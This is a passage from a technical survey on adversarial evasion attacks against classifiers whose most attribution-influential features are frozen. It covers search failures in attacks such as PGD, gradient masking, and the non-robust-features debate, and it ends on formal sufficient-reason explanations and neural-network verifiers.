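These repeated runs take time. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, 2021) introduced an attack that adjusts the budget during a single run. According to *HO-FMN* (2024), a later work on tuning it, the attack starts with an unlimited budget and tightens it as long as the current point fools the classifier. Between adjustments, it follows the gradient towards a wrong answer within the current budget. The attacker could freeze features in this attack with the same zeroing.

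Whichever method the attacker uses, the result is only an upper bound on the restricted robustness. A successful perturbation of size 0.6 proves that the restricted robustness is at most 0.6, and anyone can confirm this by checking the label of the altered input. A failed run doesn't prove that no perturbation works, because the search may have missed one. Proving that none exists below some size requires a verification method, which computes a lower bound. Hsieh and colleagues did not use these methods because they were too slow and often gave much looser estimates.

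A weak search also produces a high restricted robustness value, which matters when that value is used to grade an attribution method. If the search gets stuck more often under one ranking than under another, the comparison is unfair even though both were tested with the same attack.

It is hard to know how loose the bound can be, because nobody knows the true minimum. As a substitute, Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks, with no features frozen, and took the smallest perturbation that any of them found for each input. An attack that always matched this best result would score 100%, and none did. Scores also varied widely between implementations of the same attack. One adaptive version of PGD scored 90.9% under an $L_1$ budget in its original code and 26% in another library, largely because the second implementation used five random starts instead of one and ran out of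 its allotted computation before it could try smaller budgets.

### Flat ground and bad starting points

PGD needs a slope to follow. Suppose the frozen features contribute a constant 1 to the margin, and two remaining features matter only together:

$$m = 1 - 2x_2x_3$$

The input has $x_2 = x_3 = 0$, so the margin is 1. The margin's slopes with respect to $x_2$ and $x_3$ are $-2x_3$ and $-2x_2$, which are both zero here. A gradient search that starts at this input therefore never moves, however many steps the attacker runs, even though raising both features to 1 would give a margin of −1.

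Starting from a random point solves this. If the search begins at (0.1, 0.2) instead, the margin is 0.96 and the slopes are −0.4 and −0.2, so both features should increase. With steps of 0.1, they reach (0.6, 0.7) after five steps, where the margin is 0.16, and (0.7, 0.8) after six, where the margin is −0.12 and the decision has changed. In this example, almost any start inside the valid range would work, because slopes are zero only when one of the features is exactly zero.

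In real networks, some random starts may land in poor regions. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) describes restarts as a way to keep the search from getting stuck in a local minimum. Starting points can be chosen in several ways. The attack in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) picks them at half the best perturbation's distance from the original input, which keeps the search close to that input.

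The benefit of restarts varies. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, which suggests that a few starts are enough. But *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports a hardened network whose accuracy fell only from 57.4% to 57.2% when the attack used 100 steps without restarts. With 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, an outside evaluator reduced it to 52.9% on a sample of 1,000 images. These findings are compatible because, for an image close to the decision boundary, a small difference in loss decides whether the label flips, and the attacker needs only one of the 1,000 tries to succeed. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), just three random starts per input raised the success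 rate on every dataset tested.

Restarts mattered little in these experiments, which all let every pixel change. When some features are frozen, the search has fewer directions in which to leave a flat region, so restarts may matter more.

### A poor loss or too few steps

When a classifier is confident, its loss can be nearly flat even where its margin $m$ is steep. With two classes, the gradient of cross-entropy equals the gradient of $-m$ multiplied by $1 - p_y$. If the correct class leads by a margin of 20, $1 - p_y$ is about two billionths. A sign step still works with a tiny slope, but if the lead is large enough, the computer rounds the slope to zero and the search stalls.

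Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed that the scale of a classifier's scores can make a gradient-based attack fail. They tested a published defence for small colour photographs and found that almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and PGD with cross-entropy was ineffective. When they divided all the class scores by a constant, which cannot change any decision, the same attack gave a much lower and more accurate estimate of robustness. The negative margin largely avoids this problem. They also propose a version that divides the margin by the gap between the first and third highest scores, so that rescaling has no effect on it.

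Over 43 hardened networks, the best standard PGD variants left an average accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the negative margin. The choice of loss can matter much more on a single defence. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) reports one defence that kept 99% accuracy under an attack with cross-entropy but fell to 0% when the same attack used Croce and Hein's rescaled loss. On another defence, cross-entropy left 3% accuracy and the rescaled loss left 68%. An attacker who tries only one of these losses can therefore greatly overestimate a defence's robustness, whichever loss they choose.

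Researchers have overestimated robustness just as often by running too few steps. Pintor and colleagues re-evaluated a defence that had kept 48% of its accuracy against 10 steps of PGD and found that it kept none against 100. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) criticises an evaluation with 10 steps of size $\varepsilon/10$. A feature can then reach the edge of the budget only if all ten steps move it in the same direction, so the search has no spare steps to correct a wrong one.

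A fixed step size is a weakness because large steps overshoot and small ones make little progress. Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD begins with steps of $2\varepsilon$ and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far. None of the top-ranked attacks in the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues kept a fixed step size, and nearly all normalised the gradient or did something similar.

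A search can also fail because it continues after its first success and returns to a correctly classified point. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four widely used Python libraries returned the last point of the run, even if an earlier one had fooled the classifier. In one of their tests, this discarded valid adversarial examples for 23% of the inputs. A search can avoid this by stopping at the first success or keeping a record of the best point, as Shirian and Vadaei do.

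### Defences that hide gradients

Some defences make gradients useless without making the classifier harder to fool. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) calls this gradient masking and says it creates a false sense of robustness. (The term is unrelated to the mask that freezes features.) A defence may include a step with no usable gradient, such as JPEG compression, or add randomness that changes the gradient's direction each time. Some designers do this on purpose and others without noticing.

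When an operation has no slope, the standard remedy is to run it normally on the forward pass and treat it as changing nothing on the backward pass. For randomness, it is to average the loss over many random draws. Pintor and colleagues used this averaging, along with more attack steps and better record-keeping, against a defence that randomly transforms its input images, and the defence's accuracy under attack fell from 32% to 0%. The accuracy of another defence, which has a deliberately noisy loss, fell from 67% to 9%.

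A very small gradient is one warning sign that an image may not be robust even though an attack on it failed. In a test on small photographs, *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) measured an average gradient length of 2.07 for images where a one-step attack succeeded and 0.03 for images where it failed. For the images where it failed, following the gradient did not raise the loss even with twice the budget. Gradients from a different network raised it easily, which showed that those images were not robust.

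*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists other signs that a search has failed for the wrong reason:

- A single large step works better than many small ones.
- An attack without access to the gradients does better than one with access.
- Random guessing within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient search missed.
- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some inputs.

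The last sign is probably the most convenient to check, but it becomes unreliable once features are frozen. It normally works because an unlimited change can turn any input into any other, including one from a different class, but an attacker who must leave $S$ alone cannot make every such change. If $m = 2x_1 - x_2$ and $x_1$ is frozen at 1, no value of $x_2$ between 0 and 1 takes the margin below 1. The search fails because no allowed input changes the decision, which makes the frozen feature a sufficient reason for it. So when a masked attack fails with an unlimited budget, the failure could mean that the search broke down or that the decision is fixed. Running the attack once without the mask helps to separate the two. If it still fails with an unlimited budget, something is wrong with the search.

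### Should the attacker recompute the scores?

As the input changes, its attribution scores change, and after a few steps the top $k$ may no longer be the same features. Under the definition of restricted robustness, $S$ still comes from the original input and stays fixed. If the attacker recomputed the ranking and froze a new set during the search, some of the newly frozen features would already have changed, and some features that influenced the original decision would become free to change. The final perturbation would then no longer measure how well freezing the original top $k$ protects the original decision.

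Shirian and Vadaei also compute their importance map once, on the clean input, and leave updating it during the attack as a possible extension. Updating it would cause fewer problems in their method because the map sets a soft preference and doesn't freeze any features. The saliency attack by Papernot and colleagues recomputed its scores after every change, but it used them to decide what to alter next and had no frozen set to preserve.

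Anyone inspecting the result may well recompute the scores after the search, which can reveal the feature that the attacker changed. The run worked by hand ends at the input (1, 0.6). Gradient times input gives this input scores of (2, −2.4), so the second feature, which the attacker changed, now ranks first by absolute value. An analyst who only compares the originally influential features with their old values would see no change.

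### Searching without gradients

An attacker who cannot compute the target's gradients can run the whole search on a substitute model, but this is generally weaker. One of the hardened networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on small photographs kept 46% accuracy when the attacker had its gradients and over 64% against examples made on other models. A poor substitute makes the gap much larger. Pintor and colleagues examined a defence that compresses its inputs as JPEGs. Its designers had tested it with examples made on the same network without the compression. Such examples left the network with 51% to 74% accuracy, while an attack that took the compression into account left it with almost none.

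If the ranking also comes from the substitute model, the mask may not freeze the features that influence the target.

The attacker can also replace the gradient with queries. Nudging one feature by a small amount $h$ and reading the new margin gives an estimate of its slope:

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{m(x + h e_i) - m(x)}{h}$$

Here $e_i$ is 1 for feature $i$ and 0 elsewhere. The attacker needs one such query for every remaining feature at every step, so freezing features reduces the number of queries. But a 224 × 224 colour photograph with 5% of its values frozen still needs about 143,000 queries per step. Practical query attacks don't use a full gradient. Croce and Hein include one, Square Attack, in their test suite with a limit of 5,000 queries, partly because it can succeed where PGD fails because of hidden gradients.

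If the target returns only a label, a small change to a feature usually leaves the label the same, so the estimated gradient is zero. Decision-based attacks are designed for this case. Hsieh and colleagues also suggest them for decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, where PGD would not work even with full access to the model. A decision tree's output stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold and then jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere.

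## Why can features with low scores overturn a decision?

The attack can change thousands of low-scoring features at once. Depending on which norm limits the attacker, their small effects can add up to more than the large effects of a few high-scoring features.

### Many small weights

Suppose a classifier has a linear margin over 10,000 features, 1,000 with a weight of 0.05 and 9,000 with a weight of 0.01. Every feature of the input is 1, the baseline is all zeros, and a constant term brings the margin to 2. Gradient times input then gives each feature a score equal to its weight. With $k$ = 1,000, the attacker freezes the 1,000 features with the higher score and may change only the other 9,000.

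The best perturbation depends on the norm that limits its size. Under $L_\infty$, the attacker lowers every available feature by $\varepsilon$. Under $L_2$, the attacker changes each feature in proportion to its weight, and under $L_1$, the attacker changes only the features with the largest weight.

| Norm | Largest drop in the margin | 1,000 features of weight 0.05 | 9,000 features of weight 0.01 |
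|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ | $\varepsilon$ × sum of the weights | 50$\varepsilon$ | 90$\varepsilon$ |
| $L_2$ | $\varepsilon$ × root of the sum of squared weights | 1.58$\varepsilon$ | 0.95$\varepsilon$ |
| $L_1$ | $\varepsilon$ × largest weight | 0.05$\varepsilon$ | 0.01$\varepsilon$ |

Changing the low-scoring features works better than changing the high-scoring ones under $L_\infty$, but worse under $L_2$ and $L_1$. With an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, changing only the low-scoring features lowers the margin by about 2.8, which is enough to flip the decision. Changing only the high-scoring ones lowers it by about 1.6, which isn't enough. Under $L_2$, flipping the decision takes a perturbation of size 2.1 in the low-scoring features or 1.3 in the high-scoring ones. Under $L_1$, the sizes are 200 and 40.

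Changing $n$ features of equal weight can move the margin by an amount that grows with $n$ under $L_\infty$ and with $\sqrt{n}$ under $L_2$, but does not grow under $L_1$. Features with a fifth of the weight can therefore move the margin further than the strong ones if they are more than 5 times as numerous under $L_\infty$ or 25 times under $L_2$, but never under $L_1$. In a table with few columns, the weak ones can rarely outnumber the strong ones by that much. For example, with 5 columns of weight 0.05 and 15 of weight 0.01, the strong columns can move the margin by 0.25$\varepsilon$ and the weak ones by only 0.15$\varepsilon$, even under $L_\infty$.

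*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) was the first paper to explain adversarial examples this way. If the $n$ weights of a linear model have average magnitude $m$, an $L_\infty$ perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ can change the output by $\varepsilon m n$. This change grows with the number of features, even though no single feature moves by more than $\varepsilon$. But every feature must move in the direction that pushes the output the same way, and the attacker needs the gradient to find those directions. If the 9,000 weak features each moved up or down by $\varepsilon$ at random, the margin would typically shift by about $0.95\varepsilon$, roughly a hundredth of what the attacker can achieve.

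"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested the argument on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Moving every pixel by a quarter of its range, up or down according to the sign of its weight, raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. People can still read digits altered this much. The test doesn't show that changing only the lightly weighted pixels would have been enough, because the heavily weighted ones moved too.

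Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen, because designers choose components that make training easy. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this. Many networks consist of a large number of linear pieces joined together. If the linear explanation is right, an image and its adversarial version should lie on the same piece, but in the networks tested they lay on different pieces, and the adversarial direction was less linear than a random one.

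This is strong evidence against treating the network as one linear function between the two images. The summation argument can still hold, though, because the slopes may change from piece to piece as long as most of them keep their sign. With a single step along the starting gradient, Goodfellow and colleagues made a nonlinear digit network misclassify 89.4% of images, so the starting slopes evidently remained useful for some distance.

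### Erasing evidence and creating it

The classifier in the earlier example scored a photograph 3.1 for "horse" and 2.4 for "cow", a margin of 0.7. An attacker can make the margin negative by erasing enough evidence for "horse" to lower its score by more than 0.7, or by creating enough evidence for "cow" to raise its score by more than 0.7.

An attribution for "horse" divides the existing evidence for a horse among the picture's features. Freezing the top features protects much of that evidence, but the attacker can still create evidence for a cow elsewhere. For example, a patch of sky may contribute nothing to the horse or cow score and rank near the bottom, but the attacker can add a cow-like pattern there.

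Computing the attribution for the margin instead of the horse score only partly helps. It takes account of any evidence for "cow" already in the picture, but not of evidence that could appear. Suppose one pixel, $x_5$, affects only the cow score, to which it adds

$$10 \cdot \max(0,\ x_5 - 0.1)$$

Many hidden units in neural networks work like this, with no output until their input passes a threshold. If the pixel's value is 0.05, it adds nothing and its slope is zero. The raw gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values with a black baseline all give it a score of zero. Raising it to 0.2 adds 1.0 to the cow score, which becomes 3.4 and beats "horse". (A gradient search would need a random start to find this.)

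Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, showed that real networks respond readily to created evidence. They started with an all-black image, in which no pixel can receive credit from an attribution with a black baseline, and optimised a pattern on it to produce a requested class. They repeated this for 999 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, leaving out the class that the network already gave to the black image. The network's top answer was the requested class in 92.8% to 100% of trials on five convolutional networks and in 99.5% on DeiT-Small, which has a different type of architecture.

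Blocking updates that would raise hidden units inactive on the original black image reduced the rate on the convolutional networks to 0.4% or less. The patterns therefore seem to work by activating those units, as in the example with $x_5$. The experiment was a test of attribution methods rather than an evasion attack, and the pattern could cover the whole image without being held to a small budget. It shows that adding a pattern to a black image can change a network's decision, but not how small a change is enough.

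Li, Wang and Zhang (2021), in *Visualizing the Emergence of Intermediate Visual Patterns in DNNs*, tested whether a small attack on VGG-16, a standard image network, could create evidence for a new class. They used PGD with an $L_\infty$ budget of 1/255 and compared how much each image region mattered before and after. Most regions that strongly supported the new class after the attack had not been very important for the original class.

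Pictures of dogs that the attack made the network label as cats showed four kinds of change. Some important dog regions turned directly into cat regions. Others first lost their dog features and then gained cat features, and some became unimportant. In the fourth kind, unimportant dog regions became important cat regions. This kind is the most relevant here because an attacker who freezes the influential features can still use it. However, the regions were positions in a late layer of the network, each drawing on a patch of the image, so they don't correspond exactly to frozen and unfrozen pixels. The attack could also change every pixel, so it is unclear whether the fourth kind alone would have been enough to change the label.

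In *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021) measured how much of a targeted attack's perturbation creates evidence for the target class and how much erases evidence for the correct class. They grouped the changed pixels into components that acted together, then removed each component to see which of the two classes' scores it affected more. Across three networks and two datasets, 37% to 68% of the components mainly raised the target class's score, and the rest mainly lowered the correct class's score. The share that mainly raised the target class's score was lower in every comparison, at 17% to 52%, for networks hardened by adversarial training, which uses perturbed inputs as training examples.

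These shares count all components equally, however strong their effects were. Targeted attacks may also favour creation, since lowering the correct class's score is not enough if a third class then scores highest. Even so, creation was a large part of these attacks on ordinary networks, and an attribution for the current class alone would miss much of what made them work.

### Predictive patterns that people do not notice

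Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks respond to thousands of faint details because those details help predict the label. Ordinary training rewards accuracy, so a network learns any predictive pattern, whether or not a person would notice it. A small perturbation can reverse some of these patterns.

They call these patterns "non-robust features", but a feature in their sense is any quantity computed from the input, such as how furry an animal looks, rather than a single pixel or table entry. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and a pattern $f$ scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, the pattern is useful if

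$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if it still predicts the label after the worst allowed perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Bigl[\,\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\,\Bigr] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

Here $\Delta$ is the set of allowed perturbations. A fragile pattern meets the first condition but not the second.

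Such a pattern can be spread thinly across many pixels. Suppose each of 9,000 pixels equals $0.05y$ plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. One pixel alone predicts the label correctly only 52% of the time, but the average of all 9,000 is wrong only about once in a million. An attacker can reverse this average by moving every pixel by just over 0.1, about a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. A network can classify accurately by relying on the average, yet an attribution method gives each pixel only a tiny share of the credit.

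Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real images contain such patterns by building a training set that looks entirely mislabelled. They took images from CIFAR-10, perturbed each one slightly so that a standard network assigned it to a target class, and relabelled it as that class. A picture that still clearly shows a dog might now be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

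When they chose the target classes at random, the new network got 63.3% of the test images right, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. They also ran a stricter version in which every image of a given class received the same wrong label. If all the dogs are labelled "cat", a network that learns the visible features of dogs will call dogs in the test set "cat". The new network still got 43.7% right, so it must have learned something else from the perturbations that also predicts the labels of ordinary images. On a simplified version of ImageNet, the accuracies were 87.9% with random target classes and 64.4% with fixed ones.

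Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% and 33.4%. The second number is clearly lower than the original but still far above chance, so the main result seems solid.

One objection is that the perturbations might also contain traces of visible patterns. Ilyas and colleagues report that Gabriel Goh found a small amount of this leakage in the version with random targets. This leakage can't easily explain the results of the stricter version, where visible patterns lead to wrong answers.

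Preetum Nakkiran raised a more serious objection by constructing adversarial examples that fool one network but not others trained in the same way. Crawford and colleagues trained new networks on examples of this kind, and the networks' accuracy on ordinary images was about the same as guessing, at 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with fixed ones. These examples exploit quirks of one network, which Crawford and colleagues call "adversarial bugs", rather than patterns in the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist and claim only that fragile patterns in the data are enough to make networks vulnerable.

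Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question whether fragile patterns are generally useful. They built one set of images containing mainly fragile patterns and another containing mainly robust ones, then trained networks on each set with labels and with three methods that learn without labels. On CIFAR-10, the fragile set gave at worst 31% of the accuracy that ordinary images gave with the same method, compared with 79% for the robust set. They conclude that fragile patterns are shortcuts tied to learning from labels. This affects whether we should call the patterns "real" features, but it matters much less for evasion, because the classifiers under attack here usually learned from labels.

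### How much of the attack the patterns explain

Crawford and colleagues also estimated how often attacks use patterns in the data. For each successful adversarial example against one network, they compared the average output of four similar networks on the original and altered images. If that output changed little, they counted the example as a bug of the attacked network. If it changed about as much as it would between real images of the two classes, the perturbation had probably changed a pattern that all the networks use.

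With an $L_\infty$ budget of 1/255, 64.3% of the successful examples against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network changed the other networks' output by less than a tenth of that typical difference. The share fell to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. So the patterns explain nearly all successful attacks at 8/255 but only a minority at 1/255. The method may somewhat overstate their role, because it would also count a flaw shared by all five networks as a pattern in the data.

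These attacks could change every pixel, and the shares may be different when the influential pixels are held fixed. The thesis explains why an image can contain much useful signal that people overlook, but it doesn't show that this signal lies in the low-scoring pixels. The thesis also isn't needed to explain every case. In the two-feature example, $m = 2x_1 - 4x_2$, the second feature scores zero because it equals its baseline, and the attack works whether or not that feature predicts anything in real data.

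The location of the fragile patterns in an image is partly an open question. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of them are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless artefacts of the dataset. Freezing the influential features stops an attacker from changing the nose if it is among them. But if the attribution method spreads the credit over the whole head and the nose falls just below the top $k$, the attacker can still change it.

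## When is the attack provably impossible?

The attack cannot succeed if the frozen features alone determine the decision. A failed search doesn't prove that they do. Methods for proving it come from formal explainability, a field that uses logic and automated reasoning to explain individual decisions.

### Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations

A set of features $S$ is a sufficient reason if the decision stays the same whenever those features keep their values, whatever the others do within a stated range:

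$$m(x+\delta) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every allowed } \delta \text{ with } \delta_i = 0 \text{ for all } i \in S$$

The set of all features is always sufficient, so the interesting sets are the small ones. An abductive explanation is a minimal sufficient reason, meaning that it stops being sufficient if you drop any one of its features. A minimal set isn't necessarily the smallest, and *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) describes a decision for which $\{2, 3\}$ and $\{1\}$ are both minimal.

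A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose change can flip the decision while everything else stays fixed.

The stated range can be wide or narrow. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) gives every feature an interval of values. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) defines versions of both explanations that only consider perturbations of size $\varepsilon$ or less. Its example is a classifier that outputs 1 if $0 < x_1 < 2$ and $4x_1 \ge x_2 + x_3$, with the input (1, 1, 1). If the features can take any value, all three must be held fixed to guarantee the output. With an $L_1$ budget of 2 or less, holding $x_1$ fixed is enough, because $x_2 + x_3$ starts at 2 and would have to exceed 4 to change the output.

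If the influential features contain a sufficient reason, no change to the remaining features can flip the decision within the range that reason covers. This holds even if extra features are frozen. If the influential features don't contain a sufficient reason, some allowed change to the others flips the decision. The restricted robustness is infinite if the sufficient reason covers the whole valid range, and at least $\varepsilon$ if it covers perturbations up to $\varepsilon$.

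### A classifier with three features

Suppose each of three features is 0 or 1, and a classifier outputs 1 if $x_1$ is 1 and at least one of $x_2$ and $x_3$ is 1. At the input (1, 1, 1) it outputs 1.

Holding features 1 and 2 fixed guarantees this output, and so does holding 1 and 3 fixed. Holding only feature 1 fixed doesn't guarantee it, because the other two could both become 0. Holding 2 and 3 fixed doesn't either, because $x_1$ could become 0. The abductive explanations are therefore $\{1, 2\}$ and $\{1, 3\}$.

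Changing feature 1 alone flips the output. Changing feature 2 or 3 alone does not, but changing both does. The contrastive explanations are therefore $\{1\}$ and $\{2, 3\}$.

The two lists determine each other. A set "hits" another if they share at least one feature, and the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal sets that hit every contrastive explanation. The proof takes three steps:

1. A sufficient reason hits every contrastive explanation. If it missed one, the attacker could flip the decision by changing only the features in that explanation, while every feature of the sufficient reason kept its value.
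2. A set that hits every contrastive explanation is sufficient. If it weren't, some change outside the set would flip the decision. The changed features would include a contrastive explanation, which the set would have missed.
3. The sufficient reasons and the hitting sets are therefore the same sets, so the minimal ones are the same too.

In the example, a set must contain feature 1 to hit $\{1\}$ and feature 2 or 3 to hit $\{2, 3\}$, which gives $\{1, 2\}$ and $\{1, 3\}$. In reverse, a set that hits both $\{1, 2\}$ and $\{1, 3\}$ must contain either feature 1 or both 2 and 3, which gives $\{1\}$ and $\{2, 3\}$. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that the duality also holds for the versions limited to a distance $\varepsilon$.

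The attacker can therefore succeed exactly when some contrastive explanation lies entirely among the remaining features. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, connect these sets to the $L_0$ norm, which counts changed features. The smallest number of features an unrestricted attacker has to change is the size of the smallest contrastive explanation. Here that number is 1, but it rises to 2 if feature 1 is frozen.

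Shapley values with an all-zero baseline rank the features sensibly here. When the features are added one at a time, the output changes from 0 to 1 once feature 1 and at least one of the others are present. Adding feature 1 causes this change in four of the six possible orders, adding feature 2 causes it only in the order 1, 2, 3, and adding feature 3 only in the order 1, 3, 2, so their scores are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

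With $k = 1$, the attacker freezes feature 1, sets the other two to 0 and succeeds. With $k = 2$, the attacker freezes $\{1, 2\}$ or $\{1, 3\}$, depending on how the tie is broken, and the attack is impossible either way.

### Why the scores give no guarantee

The scores 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 don't show that freezing two features is enough. Suppose $x_3$ can also take the value 2, and that the classifier then outputs 0. The Shapley calculation only uses inputs made of 0s and 1s, so the scores stay the same. But $x_3$ can now flip the decision by itself, and the only abductive explanation is $\{1, 3\}$. If the tie-break ranks feature 2 above feature 3, the attacker freezes features 1 and 2, sets $x_3$ to 2 and succeeds.

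Other attribution methods have the same limitation. The raw gradient describes the classifier's behavior at one point, integrated gradients along a straight line, and occlusion on a handful of altered inputs. But a sufficient reason has to hold for every allowed combination of the free features.

Even methods that try to find sufficient sets often fail. Anchor, a popular explainer, returns a set of features meant to keep the prediction the same when the other features change. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) reports exact, logic-based checks of these sets for boosted tree classifiers. On four of five datasets, between 80.5% and 99.7% of the sets were not sufficient. On the fifth, a lending dataset, only 3% failed. Results were similar for SHAP when its top features were treated as such a set.

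These figures may be too harsh, because the checks allowed every combination of values, including some that might never occur. Marques-Silva acknowledges this and mentions later work that accounted for regularities inferred from the data and got less negative results on average.

### The dispute over Shapley values

In formal explainability, a feature is relevant to a decision if it appears in at least one abductive explanation. By the duality, it then also appears in at least one contrastive explanation. An attacker never needs to change an irrelevant feature, so freezing one doesn't help prevent the attack.

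Several papers from 2023 show that Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. One of Marques-Silva's examples has four binary features. The classifier outputs 1 if $x_4$ is 1 and exactly two of the other three are 1. At (1, 1, 1, 1) it outputs 0, because the first three features are all 1. Fixing those three at 1 guarantees that output, so $\{1, 2, 3\}$ is the only abductive explanation and feature 4 is irrelevant.

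Yet feature 4 gets a Shapley value of 0.17, while the other three get −0.12 each. The calculation averages an absent feature over both of its possible values instead of using a baseline, so it covers all 16 inputs. When some of the first three features are unknown, learning that $x_4$ is 1 makes an output of 1 more likely, which raises feature 4's Shapley value. Once all three are known to be 1, $x_4$ has no effect on the output.

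An attacker who ranks by absolute value would freeze feature 4 first. Even with $k = 3$, one of the first three features stays free, and changing it flips the output.

Ranking the features by signed score avoids the problem in Marques-Silva's example. Feature 4 pushes towards 1 and the others push towards 0, which is the actual output. If we rank the features by their support for that output, feature 4 comes last and the top three are exactly the abductive explanation. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) argues that in a similar decision tree neither sign describes a real role, because the irrelevant feature neither sets the prediction nor helps to change it. That is a good objection if the scores are meant to explain the decision, but not if they are only used to choose what to freeze.

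Misleading scores don't always help the attacker. In a second example from Marques-Silva, a relevant feature gets a score of 0, while an irrelevant one gets 0.08. But the two features with the largest absolute scores, −0.33 and −0.13, happen to form an abductive explanation, so freezing them still blocks the attack.

It is unclear how common the problem is. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that it can occur in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables, but does not establish which kinds of functions have it. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) counted cases for exact Shapley values and for the SHAP tool. It found exact values more trustworthy on one dataset, parity5+5, where most features are relevant and the single irrelevant one scored below several of them. According to *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), in the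 same classifier, a crucial feature can score 0 while a feature that is useless for making adversarial examples has the largest absolute score.

Much of the disagreement is over Marques-Silva's premise that a feature should have no importance if no minimal explanation can include it. A defender of Shapley values could reject this premise because the scores describe average effects over many inputs, and feature 4 matters for some of those. The values may therefore describe the function correctly but still be misleading about a particular decision. The attack concerns one decision, so relevance is the better guide to which features must be frozen. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) had already advised against these scores on other grounds, except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation.

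### How verifiers find sufficient reasons

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no allowed perturbation changes a decision. Huang and Marques-Silva use one to find an abductive explanation by elimination:

1. Start with every feature frozen.
2. Free one feature and ask the verifier whether any allowed change to the free features can flip the decision.
3. If it can, freeze the feature again. If not, leave it free.
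4. Repeat for the next feature until all have had a turn.

In the three-feature example, freeing feature 1 allows a flip, so it stays fixed. Feature 2 can be freed. Freeing feature 3 as well would allow a flip, so it also stays fixed, and the result is $\{1, 3\}$. If feature 3 had been tested before feature 2, the result would have been $\{1, 2\}$.

The order in which features are freed can also affect the size of the resulting set. Freeing the least important features first makes sense, but Boumazouza and colleagues point out that this is circular, because the purpose of the explanation was to find out which features are important. An ordinary attribution ranking can still serve as a first guess. A poor ranking may produce a larger set, but the set will still be sufficient.

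The procedure needs one query per feature, or 784 for a small handwritten digit, and each query can be very slow. Most verifiers calculate bounds on what each part of the network can output. The decision is safe if the lower bound on the margin is positive, but a negative bound may just be loose. For example, suppose two hidden units both compute $\max(0, x)$ and the margin is 0.5 plus the first minus the second. The margin is always 0.5, but if $x$ ranges from −1 to 1 and the verifier only records that each unit lies between 0 and 1, its lower bound is −0.5.

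The verifier can fix this by splitting the range at $x = 0$ and following $x$ through each half, where the network is linear. Hidden units of this kind are called ReLUs. Each is either on or off, so a network with $n$ of them has up to $2^n$ combinations to check. Verification is NP-hard, and De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban note in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) that verifiers often take exponential time in practice.

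A time limit is therefore unavoidable for large networks. If a query runs out of time, Huang and Marques-Silva freeze the feature again, as if the verifier had found an adversarial example. The final set is still sufficient, but it may contain unnecessary features.

A gradient attack can save some of this work, because if it flips the decision, the feature has to go back and no proof is needed. De Palma and colleagues do this with an attack on a restricted set of features.

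Freeing many features in one query also helps, but it isn't safe to check them one by one and then free them together. In the three-feature example, features 2 and 3 each pass on their own. Boumazouza and colleagues instead calculate a joint bound. Suppose a linear lower bound on the margin has the value $b$ at the input, and each feature $i$ can lower it by at most $c_i$ within the allowed range. Every feature in a set $A$ can then be freed at once if

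$$b - \sum_{i \in A} c_i > 0$$

With several rival classes, this must hold for each one. Finding the largest such set is a version of the knapsack problem, where the goal is to pack as many items as possible within a weight limit.

### What sizes of network are feasible

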